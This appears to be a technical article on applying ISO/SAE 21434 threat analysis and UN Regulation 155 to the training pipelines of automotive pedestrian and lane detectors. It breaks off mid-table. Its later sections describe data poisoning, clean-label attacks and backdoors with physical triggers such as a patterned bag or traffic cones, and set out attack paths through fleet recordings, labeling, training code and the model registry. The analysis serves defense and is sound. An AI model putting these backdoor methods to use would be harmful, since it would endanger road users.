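# Threat analysis of machine learning development pipelines under ISO/SAE 21434

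## How the standard assesses threats, and how a driving model is made

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, prepared it jointly. It replaced SAE J3061, a 2016 guideline, and completely reworked the guideline's contents and structure.

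The standard covers the whole life of a vehicle's electronics, from first concept to decommissioning, and prescribes no particular technology. A manufacturer has to analyze its risks, decide what to do about them and record its reasoning. Use of the standard is voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it. A new vehicle type can't get approval under UN Regulation No. 155 unless its maker runs a cybersecurity management system and has assessed the risks to the whole vehicle, as Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The 2021 edition will be the working text for some time. Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the joint working group, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, according to *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*.

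ISO/SAE 21434 was written for electronics in series-production vehicles. How far it applies to the offices and data centers where a company trains a driving model is a separate question, but its risk method doesn't depend much on the answer. The method requires an asset worth protecting, a way for someone to get hurt, and a path by which an attacker could compromise the asset and cause that harm.

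### From an asset to an attack path

Clause 15 contains the standard's risk method, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard presents TARA as a set of modules, but published accounts usually go through the steps in the same order. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) lists seven steps: asset identification, threat scenario identification, impact rating, attack path analysis, attack feasibility rating, risk determination and risk treatment.

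Before any of these, the analysts define the item, meaning the component or set of components that implements a function at vehicle level. Annex H of the standard uses a headlamp system as its example, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. When the driver switches the lamp on, a body control unit sends the command over the car's internal network to a power switch. A gateway connects that network to other electronics, including a navigation unit with Bluetooth and a cellular connection. Both radios are outside the item, but an attacker could come in through either.

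An asset is an object that has value or contributes to value and has at least one property worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the headlamp example, the asset is the message that carries the lamp request, and the property is its integrity. The analysts then identify what happens if that property fails. This is called a damage scenario, an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. In the example, the lamp goes out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a narrow fixed object such as a tree.

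A threat scenario is the potential cause of a damage scenario. For example, someone spoofs the signal, the lamp request loses its integrity, and the power switch turns the lamp off. Analysts keep damage and cause separate because one threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios, and several threat scenarios can lead to the same one.

The impact rating covers only the damage. Analysts rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences of each damage scenario separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They take the safety criteria from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. The crash into the tree is rated severe for safety. Annex H also has a milder case, in which an attacker floods the network with messages so that the car no longer receives information about approaching vehicles and the lamp stays on low beam. Its operational impact is rated moderate.

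Next come the attack paths, the deliberate actions that would realize a threat scenario. Analysts can work downward from the threat, often by drawing an attack tree whose branches are alternative ways to reach the goal, or upward from weaknesses they already know about. The spoofing path has four steps:

1. The attacker compromises the navigation unit over Bluetooth.
2. The navigation unit sends malicious control signals.
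3. The gateway forwards them toward the power switch.
4. The signals imitate a request to turn the lamp off.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

Attack feasibility describes how easily someone could carry out an attack path, on a scale of very low, low, medium and high. The standard doesn't prescribe a rating method, but its Annex G gives three example approaches, which differ considerably in how much they require of the analyst.

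The attack-vector-based approach rates the feasibility of an attack only by how close the attacker has to get. Feasibility is high for a path over a wide network, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. An attack over Bluetooth is rated medium because it has to start within radio range, which counts as adjacent.

The CVSS-based approach is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme for grading software flaws. It calculates a score, E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where the four variables are weights for the attack vector (V), the complexity of the attack (C), the privileges the attacker needs (P) and whether a user has to do something (U). Each range of E corresponds to one of the four ratings; a score of 1.05 or less, for instance, is very low.

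The attack-potential-based approach is the most detailed. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of IT products, and it adds up points for the effort an attack would take. More points mean a harder attack, and so a lower feasibility. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from Annex G:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
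| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Sum of points | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
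| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains the other factors with definitions from an older European method that has nearly the same levels. A proficient attacker is familiar with the security behavior of the system, while an expert also knows the algorithms, the hardware and the attack techniques. Organizations share restricted knowledge with each other, confidential knowledge stays inside one organization, and only a few individuals hold strictly confidential knowledge. Standard equipment is whatever the attacker already has, specialized equipment can be obtained without great effort, and bespoke equipment has to be specially built.

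The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access, and analysts interpret it in different ways. In the scheme that Breier and Hou use for hardware attacks, an owner has unlimited access to their own car, a workshop has access for hours or days (moderate), and a stranger has access for minutes to hours (difficult). The same technical step can therefore score 0 or 10 points, depending on who takes it.

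The points are also very uneven. Increasing the elapsed time from one month to six adds 13 points, more than any other single step in the table. An attack that needs two months of work can't get a high feasibility rating, even if a layman could carry it out with public information and standard equipment, because the time alone scores 17 points, which is in the medium band.

For a worked sum, Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, a paper that predates the published standard, describe an attack path with three steps. An expert needs 14 days for one step, using public information. Another step takes an expert 7 days and requires restricted information, and the last takes a proficient attacker 1 day, again with restricted information. Equipment is standard and access unlimited throughout. For the path as a whole they carry over the most demanding expertise,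 so a path with one expert step is an expert path. Treating knowledge the same way and adding up the days gives, on the 2021 table:

- elapsed time, 22 days: 4
- expertise, expert: 6
- knowledge, restricted: 3
- window of opportunity, unlimited: 0
- equipment, standard: 0

The sum is 13, so the feasibility is high by one point. Dantas and colleagues also rated the path high. But the rating depends heavily on how the analyst combines steps. Unger and colleagues add the steps' values together when an attacker has to complete every step. Scored separately, these three steps get 10, 10 and 6, and their total of 26 would make the path's feasibility very low. Analysts who agree on every level in the table could therefore rate the same path high or very low.

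Most threat scenarios have more than one attack path. The standard's example rule gives the scenario the highest feasibility rating among its paths, on the reasonable assumption that attackers prefer the easiest one. If one path scores 13 points and another 22, the scenario's feasibility rating is high, and making the 22-point path harder doesn't change it. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts attack trees with language models and also sets the risk level by the most feasible path. Companies including Xiaomi have it in their cybersecurity platforms.

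### Risk values and what to do about them

Impact and feasibility together determine the risk value, a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). An organization may define its own formula or matrix. The example matrix in the standard looks like this:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
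| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The spoofing attack on the headlamp has severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. The flooding attack has moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk value is 2. When a damage scenario involves a likely death, its impact is severe, and its risk value then depends only on feasibility, ranging from 2 to 5 according to how hard the analysts think the attack is. The most worrying damage scenarios for driving models are mostly crashes, so their risk values depend heavily on a feasibility rating that is largely a matter of judgment.

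The last step is the treatment decision, in which the manufacturer chooses among four options. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, which for the headlamp might mean cutting the link between the navigation unit and the lamp's network. It can reduce the risk with a control, such as a check that lamp requests come from the body control unit. It can also share the risk through a contract or insurance, or retain it.

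The records also depend on the decision. If the manufacturer decides to reduce a risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal, which is a concept-level requirement tied to one or more threat scenarios. For the headlamp, the goal could be "protect the integrity of the lamp request." If the manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it records its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim. Claims deserve attention because their assumptions can become outdated. For example, a server that nobody outside the company could reach when it was last checked may have become reachable since.

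### Hazard analysis, the safety counterpart

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics that happen without an attacker. Its counterpart to the TARA is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and grade each one on severity (how badly people would be hurt, S0 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen, E0 to E4), and controllability (how well the driver could prevent the harm, C0 to C3).

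These grades determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strictly the engineers must work. The top grade on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any one scale lowers the result by one level, so a potentially fatal event in a common driving situation that most drivers could handle (S3, E4, C2) is ASIL C. Ordinary quality management is enough for results below A.

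Each hazardous event then leads to a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement that carries the event's ASIL. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) carries out a HARA and a TARA side by side for a camera perception system. One of its hazards is a collision that occurs because the system fails to detect objects in conditions it has never encountered. The matching safety goal is reliable detection in varied and previously unseen driving scenarios.

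A HARA and a TARA can describe the same crash, but they assess likelihood differently. Exposure in a HARA measures how often a driving situation occurs, while feasibility in a TARA measures how much effort an attacker would need. The rarity of a situation does not protect against an attacker who can create it deliberately. Cybersecurity also has its own scale of rigor, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), and a newer concept, targeted attack feasibility (TAF), for the feasibility rating that should remain once controls are in place.

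### How a perception model is made

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with automatic emergency braking that uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. Any rating given for this car is illustrative, but its parts are ordinary. In the system that Pavlitska and colleagues analyze, the perception module turns camera images into a list of detected objects. The planning software acts on that list, so it won't brake for a pedestrian who isn't on it.

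Nobody writes down rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Instead, developers collect a large number of images xᵢ, each with a label yᵢ that gives the correct answer, usually a box around every person. The network f turns an image into a prediction, and a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, determines how. Training is a search for the parameters that make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible:

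minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of examples and ℓ, the loss, measures how wrong a single prediction is. To alter the detector, an attacker has to change something in that expression: the images, the labels, the minimization code, or the resulting parameters.

The images come from a data collection fleet of test or customer cars that record as they drive. By early 2026, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, and Waymo was using an automatic critic to pick out poor driving from over 100 million autonomous miles. The dangerous moments a detector most needs to learn from are rare, and storing everything to sort later is expensive in both storage and labeling. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) therefore proposes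 selecting data in the car, using small programs that developers write and send to the vehicles. This saves money, but it also means that software in the vehicles determines what the model learns from.

Labeling comes next, and is now done by both machines and people. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a production system, software first synchronizes the recordings, cleans them and cuts them into segments. An automatic pipeline then labels the scenes at scale, while a second pipeline pairs driving decisions with the factors behind them. Human annotators and reviewers work in both pipelines, and only reviewed output goes into the final set of labels. *AWML* (2025), an open-source framework for the Autoware driving software, similarly combines automatic and semi-automatic labeling with data mining. When one model proposes labels for training the next, its errors can carry over, which is one reason human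 review matters.

*An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes the remaining stages. Developers give each dataset a version number so they can trace it later. They split the dataset into parts and prepare the images by resizing, normalizing or varying them. They then train the model on a computer cluster, usually while experimenting with other network designs. A model that passes its evaluation goes to the model registry, a version-controlled store that also holds performance figures and notes on compatible vehicles. The release process then sends the model to the cars.

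After release, developers monitor the model's accuracy and speed and watch for anomalies. The failures they find become training examples for the next round, so the pipeline is a loop. For example, someone could stage a strange scene on a public road, and it could end up in the pedestrian detector's training set a few months later without that person breaking into any system.

### Poisoning, backdoors and tampering

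Poisoning means changing training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. The fullest public catalogue of such attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts them by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls.

Some attackers want to make the model worse overall. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies wrong labels, for example by deleting the boxes around pedestrians in a large share of the images. This may require a high proportion of bad data, and it tends to be noticed because the detector's ordinary test scores drop. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because the attacker wants errors in only a few chosen cases, so average accuracy can stay the same.

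In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples but not their labels, which still look correct. One technique is to change the pixels of a picture of an empty road slightly, until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a particular scene with a pedestrian. A human labeler sees an empty road and correctly marks it as empty, so reviewing the labels wouldn't help much. After training on enough such pictures, the network may treat the pedestrian scene as empty too. Vassilev and colleagues call this a realistic threat model, since attackers can often submit data without having any control over the labels. This is the case when a driving company records public roads and labels the footage in-house.

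A backdoor is misbehavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The first published attack, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. Later attacks fooled face recognition systems using ordinary objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. Researchers have also built clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels correct but usually need more poisoned examples.

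For the pedestrian detector, the trigger might be a pattern printed on a bag, and the car would fail to brake for anyone carrying a bag with that pattern. An ordinary release test would probably miss this failure, since nobody in the test images carries such a bag. Besides getting into the training process, the attacker also has to put the trigger in front of a car's camera at the right moment, or rely on a trigger that already appears on roads.

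Tampering means changing the training code, settings or model files directly, rather than through the data. NIST's terms differ slightly. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks on the model and its parameters, and "source code control" for the ability to alter the learning algorithm, including its random number generator or a third-party library. They also describe backdoors in the network's structure, which an attacker can plant only with access to the model's design or the training environment.

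A backdoor can come from either poisoning or tampering, and the difference matters most when someone tries to find it. Poisoned images may still be in the dataset months later, where a careful search might find them. If an attacker replaced the finished model file in the registry, all the images and labels could be sound, and an audit of the data would find nothing.

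## Whether the pipeline falls within the standard, and how it is brought in

Read literally, ISO/SAE 21434 excludes most of the pipeline. Clause 4 limits the standard to the cybersecurity-relevant items and components of series production vehicles, including aftermarket and service parts but not prototypes. Under the same clause, systems outside the vehicle "can be considered for cybersecurity purposes" but are out of scope. The clause gives the example of a back-end server, which the manufacturer runs outside the vehicle to exchange data with its cars.

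The standard covers only part of the fleet that collects data for the pedestrian detector. A customer's car that records as it drives is a series production vehicle, so its recording software is in scope. A test car is often a prototype, and the standard doesn't apply to prototypes. The training set can therefore contain two nearly identical images of the same crossing, only one of which came from a car that the standard covers. The servers that receive the uploads are external systems in both cases.

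Labeling is outside the standard's scope. A contractor's staff use office computers to draw boxes around pedestrians in images, and none of their equipment is part of a vehicle. The training cluster and the model registry are also out of scope, because they are external systems much like the back-end servers in clause 4. However, the trained detector stored in the registry is in scope, because it is software that runs in the vehicle and is therefore a component of the emergency braking item.

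The exclusion does not prevent a manufacturer from analyzing its servers, and a careful one probably will, but the standard does not require it. An assessor who checks a company against ISO/SAE 21434 would have little basis for objecting if its TARA omits the cluster.

### Ways into the pipeline

The simplest approach is to start from the detector. Clause 1 covers product development, and training is a large part of developing a neural network, so training falls within the standard even though the machines it runs on don't. The definitions also don't restrict where an attack takes place, so the steps of an attack path can happen on a public road, at a contractor's office or in a data center. In the headlamp example, the attacker enters through a Bluetooth radio outside the item. A TARA of the detector can follow an attack path to the cluster in the same way.

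Tracing a path that far doesn't give the analysts authority over what happens there. To get it, they need provisions that apply to people and servers outside the vehicle. The standard has several, but none fits the whole pipeline.

One way to bring the pipeline in is through the operational environment, the context in which an item or component interacts with other things in use. According to a note in the definitions, operational use can include use in a vehicle function, in production, and in service and repair. The registry fits quite well, since it supplies model files for the factory and for later updates. Because a cybersecurity concept contains requirements on the operational environment as well as on the item, a manufacturer could require, for instance, that the registry accept a model only with a valid signature from the training system. The cluster and the labeling environment fit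 badly, because they do their work before production and the note doesn't mention development. The note's list isn't exhaustive, but extending it to development would make almost everything the company owns part of the operational environment.

Clause 5 covers the organization as a whole and includes subsections on tool management and information security management. In the standard's numbering, RQ marks a requirement and RC a recommendation. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a table that matches the standard's provisions with general security controls, lists a requirement for tools (RQ-05-14) but only a recommendation for information security (RC-05-16).

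The tool requirement is more useful than the information security recommendation, RC-05-16. The Secure Controls Framework matches the tool requirement with controls for restricting and monitoring the tools that people use. If a manufacturer counts its labeling program and training software as development tools, it has to manage them. Counting them seems reasonable, since both shape the detector. The framework matches RC-05-16 with controls for work products, which are the results of cybersecurity activities. On that reading, RC-05-16 protects the TARA report, but it protects the training images only if the company chooses to treat them the same way.

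Clause 7 assigns responsibilities between customers and suppliers. Verifysoft's *ISO/SAE 21434 "Road vehicles – Cybersecurity engineering"* quotes two of its provisions: the customer must evaluate whether a candidate supplier can develop in accordance with the standard, and the supplier should provide a record of its cybersecurity capability. These provisions suit a company that sells a finished detector better than a labeling contractor, which doesn't develop a component and may never have heard of ISO/SAE 21434. Still, the standard defines a customer as someone who receives a service or product, so a labeling service isn't excluded. The customer and the contractor can write an interface agreement, for which Annex C has a template, that makes the contractor responsible for certain tasks, such as logging who changed which label. The contractor then has few responsibilities beyond those tasks.

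Clause 12 covers the manufacture and assembly of an item or component. It applies when the factory copies the released model file onto each car. It does not apply to training on the cluster, even though training creates the detector's parameters, because the standard treats product development and production as separate phases, and developers train and discard many models before they release one. Clause 13, which includes updates, applies when the company sends a retrained model to cars already on the road. Both clauses apply only once a model leaves the registry, which is too late to prevent poisoning during training.

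### Back-end servers in UN Regulation 155

Manufacturers may consider external systems under ISO/SAE 21434, but they must do so for type approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (consolidated text, 2025). The regulation requires an exhaustive risk assessment of the vehicle type, including its interactions with any external systems. The approval authority must refuse approval unless the manufacturer has considered every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and any other relevant risk.

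Annex 5 opens with back-end servers. It has no entry for training data, labels or models, so the middle column below is an interpretation.

| Annex 5 threat | Where it could occur in the pipeline | Mitigation in Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Staff abuse their privileges on a server | Cluster, registry | Controls that minimize the risk of insider attack |
| 1.2 Outsiders get into a server over the internet | Storage for recordings, labeling platform, cluster | Controls that minimize unauthorized access |
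| 3.2 An attack or accident causes a loss of data in a third-party cloud | Storage for recordings | Controls for cloud computing |
| 12.3 Someone manipulates software before the update process, which itself is intact | Cluster, registry | Secure software update procedures |
| 15.1 An attacker tricks an innocent person into enabling an attack | Anywhere that staff have accounts | User roles with the least access necessary |
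| 27.1 Parts or supplies contain software engineered to enable an attack | Outside libraries, pretrained networks | Best practices for hardware and software development |

Threat 12.3 in the regulation's annex describes a poisoned detector almost exactly. The company trains the model, signs it and sends it over a secure channel, and every check succeeds. The annex lists a secure update procedure as the mitigation, but that procedure would still deliver the backdoor to every car. Under paragraph 7.3.4, a manufacturer that finds a listed mitigation insufficient must ensure another appropriate one, so it has to work out its own defense against poisoning.

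It is less clear whether a training cluster counts as a back-end server. The heading in Annex 5 refers to back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field". The storage that receives customers' recordings clearly qualifies, and so does a registry that sends out updates. A cluster training the first detector for an unreleased car has no vehicles in the field yet, but it would qualify later, when it retrains the detector for an update. A manufacturer could use this to justify leaving the cluster out, but that position is weak because the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk.

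The regulation also deals more directly with contractors, because a manufacturer has to show how its cybersecurity management system handles dependencies on suppliers, service providers and its own sub-organizations. A labeling contractor is a service provider in the ordinary sense. The system must also cover the development phase, which UNECE defines as the period before a vehicle type is approved, and most labeling and training for a new model happens in that period.

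To enforce the rules, the authority checks documents and tests a vehicle of the type. It chooses the tests by sampling, with a focus on the risks that the manufacturer itself rated high. A vehicle test, like the company's own release test, would miss a backdoor unless the testers happened to use the trigger. Where the pipeline is concerned, approval therefore depends on the documents and on how seriously the manufacturer took its own risk assessment.

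### Plans for the second edition

The next edition won't settle whether the pipeline falls within the standard. Krzeszewski reported in December 2025 that the joint working group had decided in November to leave the standard's scope and structure unchanged. External systems will stay out of scope, but the new text will clarify how they relate to the vehicle and refer readers to other standards for them. The group plans to publish the new edition in 2029 at the earliest. It had collected comments on the first edition by August 2024, but two other projects delayed the work.

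Several of the group's smaller decisions would help anyone who analyzes a pipeline. The group wants to show how to conduct a TARA in different situations, for example from a supplier's viewpoint, and to give at least two examples so that readers don't treat one as a blueprint. It also plans more guidance on components that aren't developed for a particular vehicle, such as a detector that a supplier might build for several manufacturers. Separately, an SAE task force is working on how companies exchange TARA information along the supply chain.

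Since then, most news has come from the related projects. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected PAS 8475, the specification on assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, in the first quarter of 2026. BSI's list of published documents includes TR 8477, the technical report on verification and validation that the second edition will absorb, with the year 2026. The guidelines for auditing cybersecurity management systems will remain a separate document, and a replacement for the 2022 version is in ISO's approval phase. The replacement covers organizations throughout the supply chain, so an auditor could use it at a supplier of data or models. The ISO/SAE catalogue still lists the 2021 edition of the standard itself.

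### A full TARA or an information security management system

If other standards cover external systems, a manufacturer might reasonably make its information security department responsible for the pipeline. Most large companies already run an information security management system to assess and treat risks to their information across the organization. The usual standard for these systems is ISO/IEC 27001, which ISO sells in a package with ISO/SAE 21434.

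An information security management system covers the training cluster once, for every item that uses it. The automotive standard describes cybersecurity engineering for a single item, but one cluster may train the pedestrian detector, a lane detector and a system that watches the driver. Three separate TARAs would analyse the same accounts, passwords and network connections, and their results would probably differ. The staff who run the management system also know far more about cloud servers than most automotive engineers do.

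However, such a system protects information according to its value to the company, and the people in that department may not realize that a particular folder of labels determines whether a car brakes. They might guard the finished model closely because competitors want it, yet let every contractor edit the labels. Some attacks on training data don't involve a breach of information security. Someone can stage a scene on a public road for the company's own car to film, or an annotator can delete boxes through an account they are entitled to use. In both cases, every access control has worked as intended.

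A full TARA of every server seems excessive, and an information security management system alone isn't enough. It is better to do a TARA of the detector and trace each attack path back to the act that changes the data, labels, code or model. Where an attacker would first have to break into an ordinary server, the analysts can rely on the information security department for that step and record their reliance as a cybersecurity claim. If the claim is that only four engineers can write to the registry, for example, the department has to tell the analysts when that number rises. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz, a member of the ISO working group on vehicle cybersecurity, similarly advises companies to adapt their TARA, testing and supply chain management to AI, and doesn't propose a separate risk method.

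### Assets at each stage

Following attack paths into the pipeline requires a list of the things there that an attacker could compromise. STRIDE-AI is a method for making one. Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, adapted it from STRIDE, a widely used scheme from Microsoft that pairs six security properties with the threats that violate them:

| Property | Meaning for a machine learning model | Threat |
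|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | An output verifiably comes from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorized third parties can't change or add to information used or generated in the model's life cycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiability | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
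| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The analyst considers how each asset could fail to do its job, using a technique from safety engineering called failure mode and effects analysis. The kind of failure shows which property the asset has lost, and the lost property indicates the threat. For example, labels fail when someone flips enough of them, which is a loss of integrity, so the threat is tampering.

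A longer version from 2022, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, extends the list from data to models and design documents, including some assets that are easy to overlook. Developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, and changing even one validation example may end training too early. An attacker can prepare an image so that its appearance changes when software scales it down, which matters for a detector that resizes all its images. The test cases need integrity because altered ones make accuracy figures misleading. They also need confidentiality. For example, an attacker who knows the test images can choose a backdoor trigger that isn't in any of them.

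The lists need some correction before use. The general table assigns authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorization to raw data, but not integrity. Mauri and Damiani do assign it integrity in their worked example, which is surely right for fleet recordings. The definition of integrity is also too narrow, since it mentions only unauthorized third parties and so leaves out an annotator with a valid account. For labels, integrity has to mean that nobody, including the people whose job is to change them, can change them wrongly without being noticed.

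The worked example concerns a solar power company that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings. Electronic cards at the power stations sign the readings, so an outsider can't insert false ones, and the analysts can remove that branch from the attack tree. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't prevent someone there from flipping them. A driving company that signs its recordings in the car has the same problem, because a signature on an image of a pedestrian doesn't cover a box that an annotator later draws or deletes.

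Mauri and Damiani score the threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10. Tampering with the training data averages 4.4, a medium risk. They acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results and suits only quick preliminary assessments. The attack-potential points in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 are more explicit about what an attacker would need, so it makes sense for a TARA to use the assets and properties from STRIDE-AI but not the DREAD scores.

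Applied to the pedestrian detector, the method gives the following list. It is illustrative, and a real company's would be longer.

| Stage | Assets | Properties that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection fleet | Recordings; the programs that select what to record | Authenticity and integrity; for recordings also confidentiality |
| Labeling environment | Labels; the model that proposes labels; annotators' accounts | Integrity; for accounts also authorization |
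| Training cluster | Prepared images; training code, libraries and settings; validation data and test cases | Integrity; for test cases also confidentiality |
| Model registry | Model files; records of each model's version and origin | Integrity; for records also non-repudiability |
| Vehicle | The deployed detector | Integrity |

### The running example

The item is the automatic emergency braking system, and the central asset is the deployed detector, the copy that runs in customers' cars. All ratings for the detector are illustrative.

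In the damage scenario, the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian when a trigger is present, and hits them. The safety impact is severe, which is the top of the scale, so the rating doesn't reflect how many cars are affected. A backdoor reaches every car that receives the model, but it gets the same impact rating as tampering with one car's headlamp, which endangers the people around that car.

The threat scenario is that the deployed detector loses its integrity because an attacker has planted a backdoor. In this example, the detector has integrity if its parameters result only from recordings, labels, code and settings that no attacker has manipulated. Staged scenes count as manipulation even though the camera recorded them faithfully. The usual definition of integrity, that nobody has altered the file since its release, would not exclude a poisoned detector, because it is exactly the file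 that the company's own cluster produced.

With that definition, one threat scenario covers the whole pipeline. The trigger is the printed pattern on a bag, and an attacker could plant the backdoor at any of the four places:

| Place | Example of an attack path |
|---|---|
| Data collection fleet | The attacker leaves bags with the pattern along empty roads where the cars record. Annotators correctly mark the scenes as free of pedestrians, and the network may learn to associate the pattern with an empty road. |
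| Labeling environment | An annotator deletes the boxes around people who carry the bag. |
| Training cluster | Someone with access changes the training code so that it ignores those boxes when it loads the images. |
| Model registry | Someone replaces the finished model file with a version that contains the backdoor. |

Every path ends with a person with the bag crossing in front of a car that has the detector. The attacker could give the bag to a particular victim, or choose a pattern that is already popular and wait. The second option takes no effort but gives the attacker no control over who gets hurt. Analysts should decide which attacker they mean before they add up points, because the window of opportunity for the last step is quite different for each.

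The four paths are alternatives, so the easiest one sets the rating for the threat scenario. That single rating would be of limited use to the people fixing the problems, because a manager might conclude from it that money spent defending against any harder path was wasted. It is better to keep a separate rating for each place and combine them only at the end.

### Why model theft scores low

Someone who copies the detector from the registry could take years of the manufacturer's work, but a TARA gives this theft the lowest risk value, 1, however easy it is. A damage scenario has to affect a road user, which ISO/SAE 21434 defines as a person who uses a road, such as a passenger, pedestrian, cyclist, motorist or vehicle owner. The manufacturer isn't a road user, so its loss doesn't count, and the impact on road users is negligible because the cars still brake.

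Wallace Ruiz lists theft alongside poisoning and regards protecting models and datasets as essential to a manufacturer's reputation and competitive advantage as well as to safety. UN Regulation 155 partly supports this view, since its definition of risk includes harm to the organization, but the threat has to exploit a vulnerability of a vehicle. Extracting the detector from a car's computer would count, and Annex 5 lists the extraction of proprietary software from vehicle systems. Copying the same file from the registry exploits a weakness in a server, so it is mainly the information security department's responsibility.

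Theft still matters to road users when it makes another attack easier. An attacker with a copy of the detector can study it at leisure, or add a backdoor and look for a way to replace the original with the altered copy. Suppose an attack path has low feasibility because it scores 22 points, 11 of them for requiring strictly confidential knowledge of the model. If the model leaks to the public, the path loses those 11 points and its feasibility becomes high.

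## Data collection fleets: poisoned recordings and exposed storage

An attacker can poison the pedestrian detector's recordings by changing the scene in front of the cameras or by editing the files afterwards. Changing the scene requires no computer access, but the attacker has little control over which images the cars keep. An attacker who can write to the company's storage can change every pixel. In the best-documented experiments on driving models, researchers edited files. In the best-known leak from a car fleet, outsiders could read the storage, but it isn't clear whether they could also write to it.

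### From the car to storage

Suppose the manufacturer in the running example has two fleets. Its test fleet is a few dozen cars that record everything while professional drivers follow planned routes. Staff collect the disks at a depot and copy the recordings into the company's storage. The customer fleet is several hundred thousand private cars. A program in each car picks out short clips and uploads them to a server, which checks the sender and puts the clips in ingest storage, the cloud storage where recordings wait for labeling.

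Test cars are easier to target with a staged scene because they are recognizable and return to the same roads. Many are also prototypes, which the standard excludes, so a TARA may omit them. Customer cars are harder to predict, although an owner can put anything in front of their own camera. Storage is more exposed for customer fleets because they need a server that accepts uploads from everywhere at all hours, while a test-car depot can stay off the internet.

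An attacker might also tamper with recordings as they travel from the car to the server. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists interception of the data pipeline during collection as a route to poisoning. If the car encrypts its uploads and checks the server's identity, this is much harder than attacking the car or the server.

### Traffic cones as a trigger

People who worry about roadside objects usually have in mind an early experiment by Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), described in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The team planted a backdoor in models that find lane boundaries in camera images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones placed close together near the edge of the adjacent lane, one upright and one lying on its side. Cones are common enough on roads not to arouse suspicion, but the team didn't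 find this arrangement in the widely used driving datasets they checked.

They worked with TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images. They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of those images, redrew the lane boundaries there to lead the wrong way, and trained four models of different designs on the result. The poisoned share was never more than 2.8%. To measure the damage, they took the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction that the predicted lanes would give the car. The table shows the average over 50 test images with the cones in view:

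| Model | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
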